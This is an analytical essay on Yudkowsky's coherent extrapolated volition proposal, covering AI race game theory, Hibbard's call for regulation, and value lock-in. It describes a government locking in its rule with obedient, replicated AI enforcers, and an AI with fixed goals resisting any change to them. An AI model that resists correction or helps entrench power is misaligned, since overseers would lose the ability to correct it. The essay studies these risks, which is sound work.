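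Arbital acknowledges that two people's extrapolated volitions may really differ, whereas the electron has one mass whatever scientists think. At least one side in a dispute over values may therefore be disappointed. The sides can still reach an agreement as long as nobody knows which side that is, and Arbital notes that agreeing is easier before the AI has produced an answer. Yudkowsky saw the danger in finding out early. If the terrorists needed a Last Judge, he would advise them to set up a lot of safeguards, because he didn't want them to discover that everyone would end up an atheist and then be tempted to meddle.

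He also tried to discourage people from guessing what the procedure would produce. Anyone who wanted to argue about it on the SL4 list had to donate to the Singularity Institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. He imposed the fees because he thought such arguments were a distraction. Guesses could also weaken the agreement, since each convincing one gives somebody a reason to leave it.

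Finally, each side has to trust the other to run the procedure as described. The terrorists can't tell from Yudkowsky's promise whether his AI will extrapolate everyone's volition, or whether he has chosen an extrapolation distance that suits atheists. Arbital suggests that people could set up commitments or checks and balances in advance to keep the builders to the plan, but doesn't explain how these would work.

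### Two developers

The payoffs below were invented for this report. Two developers, Alpha and Beta, can each race to install their own values or carefully build the universal procedure. Each rates a future run on its own values at 100, and rates a disaster or a future run on its rival's values at 0. Each rates the universal procedure at 90, because it expects that most people would come to share its values on reflection.

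If both are careful, no disaster happens and it doesn't matter who finishes first. If only one races, it finishes first but has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 = 70. If both race, the chance of disaster rises to 50% and each is equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25.

| Alpha's payoff, Beta's payoff | Beta builds the universal procedure | Beta races |
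|---|---|---|
| Alpha builds the universal procedure | 90, 90 | 0, 70 |
| Alpha races | 70, 0 | 25, 25 |

If Beta is careful, Alpha gets 90 by being careful and 70 by racing, so it has no motive to race. If Beta races, Alpha gets nothing by being careful and 25 by racing. Alpha's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts Beta. If p is the probability that Beta builds the universal procedure, being careful is worth 90p to Alpha and racing is worth 70p + 25(1 − p), so being careful is better when p is above 25/45, or about 56%.

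Now suppose both developers expect to do badly under reflection and rate the universal procedure at only 50. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 70 beats 50 and 25 beats 0. So both race and get 25, when they could have had 50 each. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky wrote that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in one, but he didn't explain how. Altruism may not be enough here, because both developers may already be altruists who disagree about what is good for everyone.

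The outcome also depends on how much the developers dislike each other's values. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included this in a 2016 model of AI races, in which firms can cut safety to increase their chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that they called it enmity and measured it from 0 to 1. At 1, the case shown in the table, a rival's victory is as bad for a developer as a disaster.

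Suppose enmity is only 0.2, so that each developer rates a future run on its rival's values at 80. If Beta races, Alpha gets 0.7 × 80 = 56 by staying careful. If Alpha races too, it gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80) = 45. If the universal procedure is again worth 90, Alpha does best by being careful whatever Beta does, so it no longer has to trust Beta. Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar effect without changing what anyone values. A rival that will run the universal procedure isn't much of a threat, because its victory is worth 90 instead of 0.

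But developers may want to be first for reasons unrelated to the AI's values, such as money or military power. Suppose the original table also included a prize worth 150 for whoever finishes first without a disaster. If both developers are careful, each can expect 90 + 0.5 × 150 = 165. A developer who races against a careful rival can expect 0.7 × (100 + 150) = 175. Racing is again the better choice, even though neither developer objects to the universal procedure.

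People also race because others do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The game was much simpler than real AI development, but the result suggests that a careful developer may find it hard to stay careful once it falls behind.

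### Would careful projects have anything to fight over?

In 2004, Yudkowsky was unsure how much of this mattered. He wrote "I honestly don't know" about whether projects would still have anything to fight over if one excluded those run by a Dennis and those without the moral caution to fear their own flaws. As far as he knew, only one project had that kind of caution, so nobody had tested whether two such projects could agree. He guessed that they would agree that they didn't know, and that they could agree not to care until they did.

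Yudkowsky worried much more about careless AI projects than malicious ones. If al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he expected it to fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which would be no worse than filling it with smiley faces. He thought well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital were far more likely to cause such a disaster first. He suspected that people preferred to talk about terrorists because it gave them an excuse to go back to arguing about politics.

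This is a good reason to work on the technical problem first, but people could still have something to fight over once it is solved. The builders' values hardly matter while nobody can aim an AI at chosen values, but once that is possible, it matters a great deal who can do it. The careless builders wouldn't use Yudkowsky's procedure in either case.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard thought the fight would start much earlier, and that Yudkowsky was wrong to leave politics out. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that corporations would build AIs that valued profit and governments would build AIs that valued political and military power. Individual researchers might want to serve everyone, but rich organizations would hire them, buy their work or seize it. He wanted a public movement to push for government regulation of AI, like that of cars, household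 chemicals and pollution, with an agency to monitor its development.

Hibbard repeated the objection in his December 2005 critique of the new essay, although he granted that it had dropped some terms the older design left undefined. As he read it, the essay advised people to ignore politics because well-meaning and malicious designers were equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI. He thought this meant a Friendly AI could come about only if the Singularity Institute built it before anyone else. He found that hard to imagine when its competitors included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

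Even if the Institute built the AI first, Hibbard expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. By Hibbard's account, the government did this to Davida because his work threatened its ability to break foreign codes.

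Hibbard also asked what would happen if the AI found no coherent volition and shut down safely, as Yudkowsky intended. Nothing would then stop other groups from building a superintelligence by other means. He thought the Institute's supporters would lose if they then entered politics to prevent it, because voters would be getting enormous benefits from increasingly intelligent systems. Since he also thought the volitions would probably fail to converge, he concluded that the theory would have no real impact on the future.

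Yudkowsky's closest known answer on the SL4 list came in May 2003, more than two years before this critique, when he replied to Hibbard's first version, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that if the builders make an AI that can improve morally and that represents the whole species, nobody controls a variable that predictably makes the outcome better for some people than for others. He added that anyone who knew how to give an AI any values would also know how to give it representative ones. In his view, people who tried to build an AI that served only profit or power wouldn't understand enough to succeed, so they were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

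Yudkowsky also thought Hibbard was imagining AI that many organizations would improve gradually, at about the same rate, and that government workers could inspect for safety. He was worried instead about a single AI that improved itself very quickly. He saw no chance of forcing someone to build a Friendly AI against their will, since it was hard enough for people who wanted to. Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the odds. Hibbard answered that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he didn't claim to have all the answers about how to regulate. Hibbard later wrote a draft regulation at the Institute's request.

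Yudkowsky's reply is convincing only if nobody can guess how the builders' choices will affect the result. But the terrorists in his own essay chose a medium extrapolation distance because they thought it would favour Islam, so the distance is already something people might fight over. His reply also doesn't cover the Davida case. A government that seized a working project could keep its researchers, and it might want control of the AI for security reasons without objecting to the procedure.

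Regulation wouldn't end the conflict either, since people could fight over who controls the regulator. Still, the two proposals are compatible, because a government could in principle require developers to use a universal procedure. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (May 2006) asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through government action.

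### The race in 2026

In 2004 Yudkowsky could think of only a handful of projects that might even dabble in this kind of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a race, presumably between the United States and China, in which officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed unacceptable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the competitors as seeking strategic or economic advantage. A universal procedure for choosing the AI's values would still leave them that advantage to fight over.

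## Avoiding permanent moral error

Even if nobody fights over the AI and a careful team gives it values that nearly everyone alive accepts, those values may be badly wrong. In 1800, millions of people accepted slavery as normal. Yudkowsky doubted that his own generation had stopped making such mistakes. He wrote in 2004 that people didn't have to be very old to remember black Americans riding at the back of the bus, and he expected humanity to one day recognize some ordinary modern practice as a crime. He couldn't know which, so he gave varied examples, including keeping chimpanzees in cages, sending children to school, and not knowing the basic laws of physics.

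Societies could give up practices like slavery because nobody had the power to make such practices permanent. A superintelligence with fixed goals might have that power.

### How an error becomes permanent

An agent with a constant utility function has a reason to prevent any change to that function. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want to kill anyone, so he would probably refuse it. Builders of a benevolent AI want this kind of stability, but it protects bad values just as well. According to the paper, an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

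More intelligence wouldn't correct the AI's moral errors. In 1800, it might have predicted that almost everyone would condemn slavery two centuries later, but its rule gives no weight to what people will think, so it would learn only to expect opposition. Letting its values drift wouldn't help either, because most random changes would make them worse.

People could also make their values permanent on purpose. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, a dominant government wants to preserve its constitution forever. It could take four steps:

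1. Train an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give this AI the means of enforcement, such as control of the army and police, and have it stop anyone from building disloyal machines.
3. Store copies of it in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the working copies still have the same goal.

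The last step would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Until now, rulers have died and have never fully controlled what the next generation believed. One example in the essay is a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. A government wouldn't need all this at the start. If it can secure ten years in power, use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more, it may reach what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions that countries might also bind themselves with irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating hurts them.

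*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias to the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that only a sudden takeover by a self-improving AI seems remotely capable of locking in values this way, and is skeptical that one will happen. It adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a moral error lasting a billion years would still be very bad. The doubt about a sudden takeover matters more, since Yudkowsky expected one. Someone who shares that doubt would still have to explain why a government couldn't lock in its values with the four steps above, which need a powerful and obedient AI but not a sudden takeover.

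### Proposals with no way back

Yudkowsky used the term "Singularity Regret" for a future in which humankind spends eternity wishing that the programmers had done something differently. He complained that he had seen no other proposal for AI morality that took this possibility into account, and that people offered moral principles without asking what would happen if they had got them wrong.

Yudkowsky thought the principles that programmers wrote into an AI could fail in several ways. The programmers might not be the wisest people alive, and even the wisest might not be wise enough. Humanity might also outgrow a good set of principles after a few million years, however carefully they were written. He concluded that the other plans he had heard "would fail even if they succeeded".

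This was a little harsh on Goertzel, who had suggested in 2002 that an AI should stay in regular contact with Friendly humans. But he mainly wanted to keep the AI's idea of Friendliness from drifting, and contact would do much less to correct an error that the AI and the humans shared.

### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition an initial dynamic because he meant it to run first and then determine what should replace it. He put the AI's question in three increasingly general forms: which procedure for extrapolating volition people would want, what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and what code humanity would want to run. Yudkowsky allowed that the answer to the last question might not be an AI, and that humanity might choose a legislative procedure, a constitution or a god. If people's extrapolated volition was that no one should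 act on it, the AI would shut down in an orderly way.

The programmers therefore need a procedure that is precise enough to run and good enough to answer very complex questions, but it doesn't have to be the best one. Yudkowsky compared this to building a seed AI, which its builders can tinker with for years before it can rewrite itself. He called the rewriting renormalization, meaning that the system uses its own standards to judge and change its parts, including those standards.

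The same mechanism is supposed to correct moral errors. Suppose that if people knew more about chimpanzees, they would come to see caging them as an atrocity within fifty years. An AI that followed current opinion would allow the cages until opinion changed, and one with a constant utility function that ignored chimpanzees would allow them forever. Under the 2004 proposal, the AI acts on what people would decide after learning more and thinking longer, so it can respond to the objection before anyone makes it. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." He stressed that this wasn't an extra clause, an "Eleventh Commandment", because following people's volitions already includes following their wish to change the rules.

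Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI keeps trying to do what humanity would decide until people's extrapolated volitions replace the procedure, and it would resist a thief who wanted to change that aim. Unlike an AI built with the fixed values of 1800, it follows a judgment that can improve.

However, the AI has to use the extrapolation to find errors in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky joked about a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves. It would never detect Fred's objections, because it isn't modeling Fred. A more realistic flaw might also go undetected. If the AI underestimates how much people care about privacy, it will also underestimate how much they would mind losing it. Yudkowsky expected an AI that couldn't predict human moral judgments to fail early, visibly and harmlessly. That seems plausible for judgments people already make,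 since the AI can check its predictions against them. But it can't check its predictions of what wiser people would say until such people exist. An outside check, such as the Last Judge, would therefore still be useful.

### Growing into direct voting

Yudkowsky didn't want the AI to guess on people's behalf forever. A person's present decision has some weight in their volition, but a prediction that they will later be horrified by that decision can outweigh it. He thought this was the only reason direct voting is a bad idea for now. As people learn more and gain experience, they will regret fewer of their decisions, and their votes will more often match their volitions. Eventually a direct vote could settle the matter by itself. The programmers wouldn't have to set a date for this, because control would pass to voters as their votes and volitions came to match.

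Samantha Atkins asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting an alien "gift". Yudkowsky answered that the best solution he could imagine was to live under the AI's protection for a while, as "a breathing space to grow up". He also said he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match the AI's predictions about humanity, and that he needed to make his own decisions so that he could someday grow up and vote.

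The weakness here is that the AI estimates how far people's votes are from their volitions. If its model of those volitions is biased, it will keep treating sensible votes as mistakes, and control may never pass to the voters. Direct voting would be a good sign that the procedure had worked, but the prospect of it doesn't protect people from a faulty procedure.

### What changed after two days

The unexpected insight that Yudkowsky had joked about in his introduction was that he had been describing two things at once. One was a first procedure for asking what humanity wants, and the other was a society for people to live in, which he called a "Nice Place to Live".

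Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would set a small number of background rules for that society and leave the details of people's lives alone. These rules would be something like laws of nature. One of today's rules is that people age, slowly lose neurons and die, and he wanted the opposite. He also wanted people to be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time and predict their effects, which he thought would make the future easier to understand than any modern legal system.

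In 2004, Yudkowsky decided to leave such rules out of the first procedure because each one makes the AI harder to build and might be a mistake. People may not want to live inside their volition, and if they do, a decent first procedure should be able to work out the rules. Some rules are also much harder to remove than to add.

Yudkowsky's own rules about coherence and influence could also make a mistake permanent. They required broad agreement before the AI did anything specific, and that could include changing the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI acts only when 90% of extrapolated volitions agree, but people would be better off with a threshold of 70%. If 80% want to lower the threshold, they can't, because lowering it takes 90%. The mistaken threshold stays in place, much as a mistake in a constant utility function would. Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to live in a world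 that required compromises about rules but not about meta-rules, the rules for making rules. He added that "initial dynamics should not start out having already taken one-way steps."

Yudkowsky therefore made the rules of compromise optional. The first procedure might still include them, but only if they didn't make it too hard for people to reach a better procedure, and a sufficiently strong majority might be able to rewrite the first one completely. Dropping the rules makes it easier to correct the programmers' errors, but also easier for a majority to make its own. He left the correction visible in the final text to show that he was still working on the problem, and wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

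Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) draws a similar distinction. Because past utopias often look dystopian to later generations, it recommends aiming for a waystation from which society can still reach many good futures. It compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows an education will keep options open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends delaying events that might force civilization onto one path. But *Viatopia* also says the waystation should be stable enough to be hard to overturn, which is close to the inertia Yudkowsky was trying to remove. Making the first arrangement hard to change keeps one majority from ending it, but making it too hard to change preserves the mistakes of the people who set it up.

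### Why not grant everyone their own wish?

Some readers preferred an AI that followed each person's volition separately, which would avoid a tyranny of the majority. Yudkowsky thought this could make sense as a final arrangement but not as the first one. Separate volitions could not rewrite the rules that define who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another, so the programmers would have to get those rules exactly right on the first try. A collective procedure could decide to give everyone a sphere of their own, a change Yudkowsky called "a one-way hatch" because it could not be reversed.

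Yudkowsky's main example was infants. The expectation that a six-month-old will grow into an adult human comes from its genes and its parents, not from any plan of its own. An AI that followed only the infant's own volition might develop its mind in some other direction and produce what he called a "super-infant". People with Alzheimer's disease or brain damage pose a similar problem, because they may lack the complexity to want what others would call a rescue.

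Yudkowsky called sending infants off in this way "following philosophy off a cliff", but admitted that a thirty-second-century civilization might disagree and ask who he was to judge. Humanity might instead require immature minds to grow up before choosing their own course, as a six-year-old would have to reach eighteen. A collective procedure could adopt either view. An individual procedure would settle the question at the start, because it would count nothing outside the infant unless the infant's volition asked for it.

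Yudkowsky added that if he was wrong to let a majority overrule infants, the majority would correct his folly "with no harm done". That is too optimistic, since a majority that is wrong about infants has no particular reason to correct itself. The ban on one-way steps also applies only to the programmers. Yudkowsky trusted extrapolated humanity not to make permanent errors, but its first decision could still be irreversible, like the unrepealable bill of rights he thought people might adopt.

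### 1800 looks at 2000

Before the AI starts, its builders may want to look at the future it predicts and stop the AI if something is wrong. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should "have a veto over the future," since the builders would be judging that future by present moral views, which the proposal is supposed to improve on.

Yudkowsky imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. Many would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to accept a few white people's opinion that black people were persons. Even abolitionists might wonder whether ending slavery had been a good idea if it led to interracial marriage. *The Matrix* and the dancers on MTV would also baffle someone from 1800. Yudkowsky found even the characters in 1950s films stranger than most fictional aliens. He thought the future was guaranteed to horrify people today because things would get better.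 People might abandon private property, or upload everyone's mind to computers whether they liked it or not.

If he was right, horror is poor evidence that a future is bad. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge starts out 80% confident that the AI has produced a good future, and that 90% of good futures and 99% of bad ones contain something horrifying. After seeing something horrifying, the judge's confidence should fall only to 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.99), or about 78%. To learn more, the judge would have to work out why the future contains the horrifying thing and whether the reasons are good, which is the kind of moral question that people in 1800 got wrong.

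Doing without a veto means trusting a procedure that nobody has seen work. Yudkowsky thought neither option was trivial, and wrote that the problem deserved its own essay, which he might not have time to write. One argument for the veto is that people can recover from wrongly stopping a good AI if they get another chance, but may be unable to recover from starting a bad one. But builders who keep rejecting futures will steer the outcome toward the morality of their own time. So a veto guards against disaster only if the builders use it sparingly, in which case some disasters will still get through.

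### Does reflection improve moral views?

All this assumes that people who know more and think longer end up with better values. Yudkowsky's evidence was that humanity's moral ideas had "improved greatly" over the last few thousand years. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that past progress is weak evidence for this kind of assumption. People today judge history by values that history gave them, so it is no surprise that it looks like progress to them. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be more authoritarian, and people might regard that as progress too. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case they might not survive the end of human labor.

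Even real moral progress may have come from something other than reflection. Oppressed people argued, protested and went on strike until others listened. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. Yudkowsky's caged chimpanzees can't either, and neither could artificial minds designed to enjoy servitude. Under the proposal, protection for all of them would depend entirely on whether people came to care after learning more, without anyone forcing them to listen.

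Some recent work supports Yudkowsky's hope. *Bounded Morality* (2026) argues that moral disagreement may last because people with limited reasoning approximate the same moral objective in different ways. If so, thinking faster would remove some of the disagreement. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) cites moral psychology research in which people from different cultures reached similar conclusions when they had the same evidence and reasoning processes. Both arguments are about agreement, though, and people can agree on something wrong.

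London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, proved that, under broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by refining its values before it acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realize that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. The gain comes from being able to choose between the refined options. If "divide the orange" is worth 10 to the arborist, and reflection splits it into a version worth 14 and a version worth 6, the average is still 10, but the arborist can now choose the version worth 14.

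The theorem has limited bearing on moral progress. London and Mohseni measure the gain by the agent's own standards, and assume that the agent doesn't expect reflection to make an option look better or worse on average. They also set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences, and model reflection as spelling out commitments the agent already has. A slaveholder who reflected in this way might only become a more consistent slaveholder. The theorem doesn't cover larger changes, such as Fred outgrowing his hatred of Steve.

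*Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticizes the premise that an idealized, hypothetical state reflects human values more truly than people's messy present preferences do. Yudkowsky would probably reply that people themselves wish to be better than they are. That is a good reply when the person would recognize the improvement, as with Fred and the murder, but a weaker one for distant volitions that today's people can't understand.

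The result can also depend on how people reflect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot moved people's moral judgments in a chosen direction, and that the change lasted 14 days. An AI that extrapolates Fred's volition has to decide which arguments its model of Fred hears, and those decisions may affect the result as much as Fred's character does.

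Reflecting as a group may not help people avoid lasting error. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled a group of people who consult an AI that learns from them. The people treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once. With N − 1 people, let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group is certain not to settle on the truth, yet it becomes very confident. For 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues also found sustained drops in the diversity of ideas in real users' messages after new GPT versions were released, along with some increases.

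Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people as if they "had grown up farther together", so the AI would face a similar danger. It could avoid double counting by tracking where each simulated opinion came from, which real users can't do. But the model is still a reason for the builders not to treat strong agreement among extrapolated people as proof that those people are right.

### Would different starting points end somewhere acceptable?

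Yudkowsky had conceded that different first procedures might lead to different final ones. He suggested that the AI might survey the possibilities and ask what humane philosophers would think of them. If no single one stood out, he would accept any of them as long as "we end up in a Nice Place to Live."

Forethought gives reasons to expect people's moral views to diverge as they reflect more. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People may agree now only because they have done little moral reflection so far. They agree on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person who wants the most intense pleasure and a person who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible will want very different lives.

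People would also have to choose how to reflect. They could give more weight to their first intuitions or to simple theories, and they could let themselves move far from their original views or only a little. Forethought argues that if there is no objective moral truth, nothing ensures that everyone makes the same choices. If there is such a truth, people are more likely to agree about it but may not want to act on it. Programmers would make similar choices when setting the extrapolation distance and the order of evaluation in Yudkowsky's procedure, and different settings might lead to different futures.

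But Forethought was testing a stronger claim than Yudkowsky needed. It asked whether most people would converge on the correct moral view, closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could have. Yudkowsky needed only enough agreement to prevent disasters and choose an acceptable successor. Today's shared wishes for health and safety may be enough to prevent disasters. Whether they are enough to choose a successor is more doubtful, because the successor might control the future for a very long time, and small differences in its rules could matter enormously.

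Forethought considers compromise a likelier route to a very good future than agreement. For example, one group might turn the Milky Way into a comfortable, familiar utopia while another, which wants as much happiness as possible, takes all the other reachable galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they want. Threats could ruin such bargains, and so could a majority that banned things only a minority valued. Yudkowsky's two-day correction is therefore riskier than he suggested. Letting a strong majority rewrite the first procedure does little harm if people's volitions converge, but if they don't, the majority can abolish the compromise that would have given the others most of what they wanted.

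## What the 2004 proposal kept and what it discarded

Yudkowsky meant the 2004 essay to revise only what a Friendly AI should aim at. But in his 2001 design, the AI's aims depended on how it learned them, so changing the aims meant changing much of the rest of the design.

| 2001 | 2004 | Kept or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the structure before the content | Work on the procedure and don't argue about its results | Kept |
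| Programmers will almost certainly make errors | The first procedure only has to be good enough to replace itself | Kept |
| The AI's values don't depend on who built it | The builders get no larger vote than anyone else | Kept |
| The AI judges and rewrites its own parts | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself | Kept, with a different judge |
| The AI shuts down if it has no reason to prefer any outcome | The AI shuts down if humanity wants nothing coherent, or doesn't want it to act | Kept, with a different trigger |
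| Altruism adds up across people like laser light | Love adds up across people like laser light | Kept |
| Programmers' statements are evidence about Friendliness | The AI predicts decisions from models of people's minds | Changed |
| The AI aims at something outside itself | The AI's decisions approximate humanity's | Changed |
| The AI reasons about morality like a human philosopher | The AI is an optimization process | Changed |
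| The AI's values rest on traits that nearly all humans share | They rest on whole individuals who grow up together | Changed |
| Requests and consent are the default content | No rights are built in | Dropped |
| Every good team ends up with the same AI | There may be several acceptable endpoints, or none | Changed |
| Objective morality is a live possibility | It is unlikely and needs no special code | Changed |
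| Injunctions, wisdom tournaments and limits on the speed of self-improvement | Not discussed | Unknown |

### What carried over

In 2004, Yudkowsky told readers who wanted to study Friendly AI to "look to the structure, not the content." His essay is nevertheless about content, but that content is a procedure for finding out what humanity wants, so he still didn't have to write down any moral rules.

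He also still expected programmers to make mistakes. By his 2004 account, when he first took the problem seriously, at about twenty, he began by asking what would happen if they failed on the first try. He then thought that an AI with a constant utility function wouldn't let anyone tamper with it, so he needed a function that people could correct and that would stay correctable while the AI rewrote itself. Both designs try to provide one. In 2001 he imagined a later researcher writing a better text, "Creating Friendlier AI", with a completely different philosophy, and wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself to match. The first procedure in the 2004 proposal could similarly write its own replacement.

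In the 2001 design, the AI itself did the judging. It would learn its programmers' shapers, the causes behind their moral beliefs, and use all the shapers together to test each one. Yudkowsky gave the example of a proposal to count requests from people whose surnames start with P half as much as everyone else's. Most people reject this at once because they feel that unequal treatment needs a reason. An AI that had learned this shaper would reject it too. Under the 2004 proposal, the AI would reject the rule because people would. If most extrapolated people wanted the rule, the 2004 AI would have no grounds to reject it, but the 2001 AI might still dismiss it as arbitrary.

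Yudkowsky still wanted to keep the programmers' values out, but his approach changed a little. In 2001 he expected the AI to learn for itself that programmers shouldn't have undue influence, since nearly everyone believes this. In 2004 he described avoiding that influence mainly as a duty of the programmers, who had to behave well before the AI started running.

### From the programmers' word to people's minds

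Under the 2004 proposal, the AI would predict people's decisions from models of their minds, instead of treating its programmers' statements as evidence as it did in the 2001 design. Yudkowsky wanted what people would decide to be a question of simple fact.

Yudkowsky had gone part of the way in 2001. If a programmer approved of something without quite knowing why, the AI would assume the approval had a cause in the programmer's mind and look for it. He called this kind of reference to an unknown cause an anchor. He suggested that a superintelligent AI could find the cause with a harmless brain scan, because what happened in the programmer's head is a physical fact.

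The AI could also correct a programmer's reasoning. If it worked out that a programmer's moral judgment came from a sound principle and a false belief, it would replace the belief with the truth and reach a better judgment from the same principle. Elsewhere in the 2001 text, Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both want fewer accidents. If a Dexter programmer said that driving on the right is moral, the AI would trace this judgment to a wish to prevent accidents and a belief that the right is safer. If the left were actually safer, the AI would conclude that people should drive on the left. In the 2004 proposal, the AI would give Fred box B by the same reasoning.

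A superintelligent AI was also supposed to act on what its programmers would have said. Yudkowsky admitted that this would be annoying if a human did it, since no human can predict another well enough. Partly for that reason, he told people in 2004 not to extrapolate their friends' volitions very far.

The larger change was that the AI would consult the minds of all six billion people, including the programmers, who had been its source of knowledge about Friendliness in 2001. This removes a weakness of the simple 2001 design, in which the AI could hardly be more confident about Friendliness than about its programmers. But the programmers still have to teach the AI what "volition" means before it can predict anyone's. A mistake in teaching this would affect every prediction, and a lie would do as much damage as in the 2001 design.

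Hibbard thought the new method of learning was inconsistent. Yudkowsky had made fun of AIs that learn values from people's expressions of happiness, saying they would fill the solar system with smiley faces, yet he expected his own AI to recognize when people would scream. This partly misreads the essay, in which a scream stands for an objection that the AI predicts from its model of a person, rather than a sound it detects. But Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky didn't explain how his AI would learn to read people reliably when other AIs couldn't. If both kinds of AI can read people equally well, the advantage of Yudkowsky's has to come from what it does with the information.

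### Deciding as humanity would

Michael Roy Ames, a member of the SL4 list, understood the collective volition as data that the AI would use to work out what humans want, before planning how to achieve it. Yudkowsky replied on 12 June 2004 that the AI's own decisions were to approximate humanity's, so running a correctly working AI would be the same as putting humanity's volition into effect. He said the volition was neither data nor something external that an independent AI tries to satisfy.

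The 2004 proposal breaks with external reference semantics, in which the AI aims at something outside itself but uses its own method of choosing, taking the action most likely to achieve that aim. Under the 2004 proposal, the method of choosing also comes from people.

Suppose people rate a marvelous future at 100, a decent one at 55 and a ruined one at 0. Plan A has a 60% chance of the marvelous future and a 40% chance of ruin, while Plan B leads to the decent future for certain. Plan A's expected rating is 60 and Plan B's is 55, so an AI that maximizes the expected rating chooses Plan A. But if people would refuse to gamble with their future, an AI that makes the decision they would make chooses Plan B.

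If someone's decisions are consistent in the way that expected utility theory requires, refusing the gamble means their ratings must be wrong, because the ratings only summarize their decisions. Yudkowsky pointed out that the original mathematics deduces what someone wants from what they decide, not the other way around. Humans aren't that consistent, so no set of ratings will reproduce all their decisions, and an AI that works only from ratings will sometimes do what people would have decided against.

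The 2004 proposal kept the idea that the AI might be wrong. The AI's approximation of what humanity would decide could be inaccurate, just as its description of Friendliness could differ from Friendliness itself in the 2001 design. But the 2001 argument for why the AI would listen to its programmers depended on the AI wanting to achieve a goal it was uncertain about. Yudkowsky could have adapted this argument, since an AI that wants to approximate humanity well also has a use for more information, but he didn't do so in the post or the essay.

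The new idea resembles another part of the 2001 design. Under causal validity semantics, the AI could question the design of its goal system as well as its goals, because both came from fallible programmers. If nothing else settled a question, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to "make the same decision your human programmers would make", or the one that a normative human (roughly, one who reasons without error) would ask for. The 2004 proposal made this last resort its main idea and replaced the programmers with humanity. In the June post, Yudkowsky admitted that he wasn't sure how to define the idea formally.

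### From a philosopher to an optimization process

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted an AI with "all the structure of a human philosopher", able to handle any moral problem a human could. He wrote that the target was Martin Luther King, not a lumbering robot. He also described the AI as a messenger that people would send ahead to find humanity's destiny. He called his conclusion about the philosopher recent and very tentative, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it needed correction.

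In the 2004 proposal, King is one of the people whose love the AI adds up, and the AI has no moral opinions of its own. Yudkowsky apologized for still calling it an AI, since "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He considered it an advantage that humanity never hands its destiny to an external god, even a humane one. But he did not rule out building one, writing that "Applied Theology" was still an option if extrapolated volition didn't work out.

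The 2004 proposal lost a safeguard when it gave up the idea of the AI as a philosopher. The ideal AI in the 2001 design would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong about it. Under the 2004 proposal, if people's extrapolated volitions go wrong, the only independent check is whoever can stop the AI before it starts.

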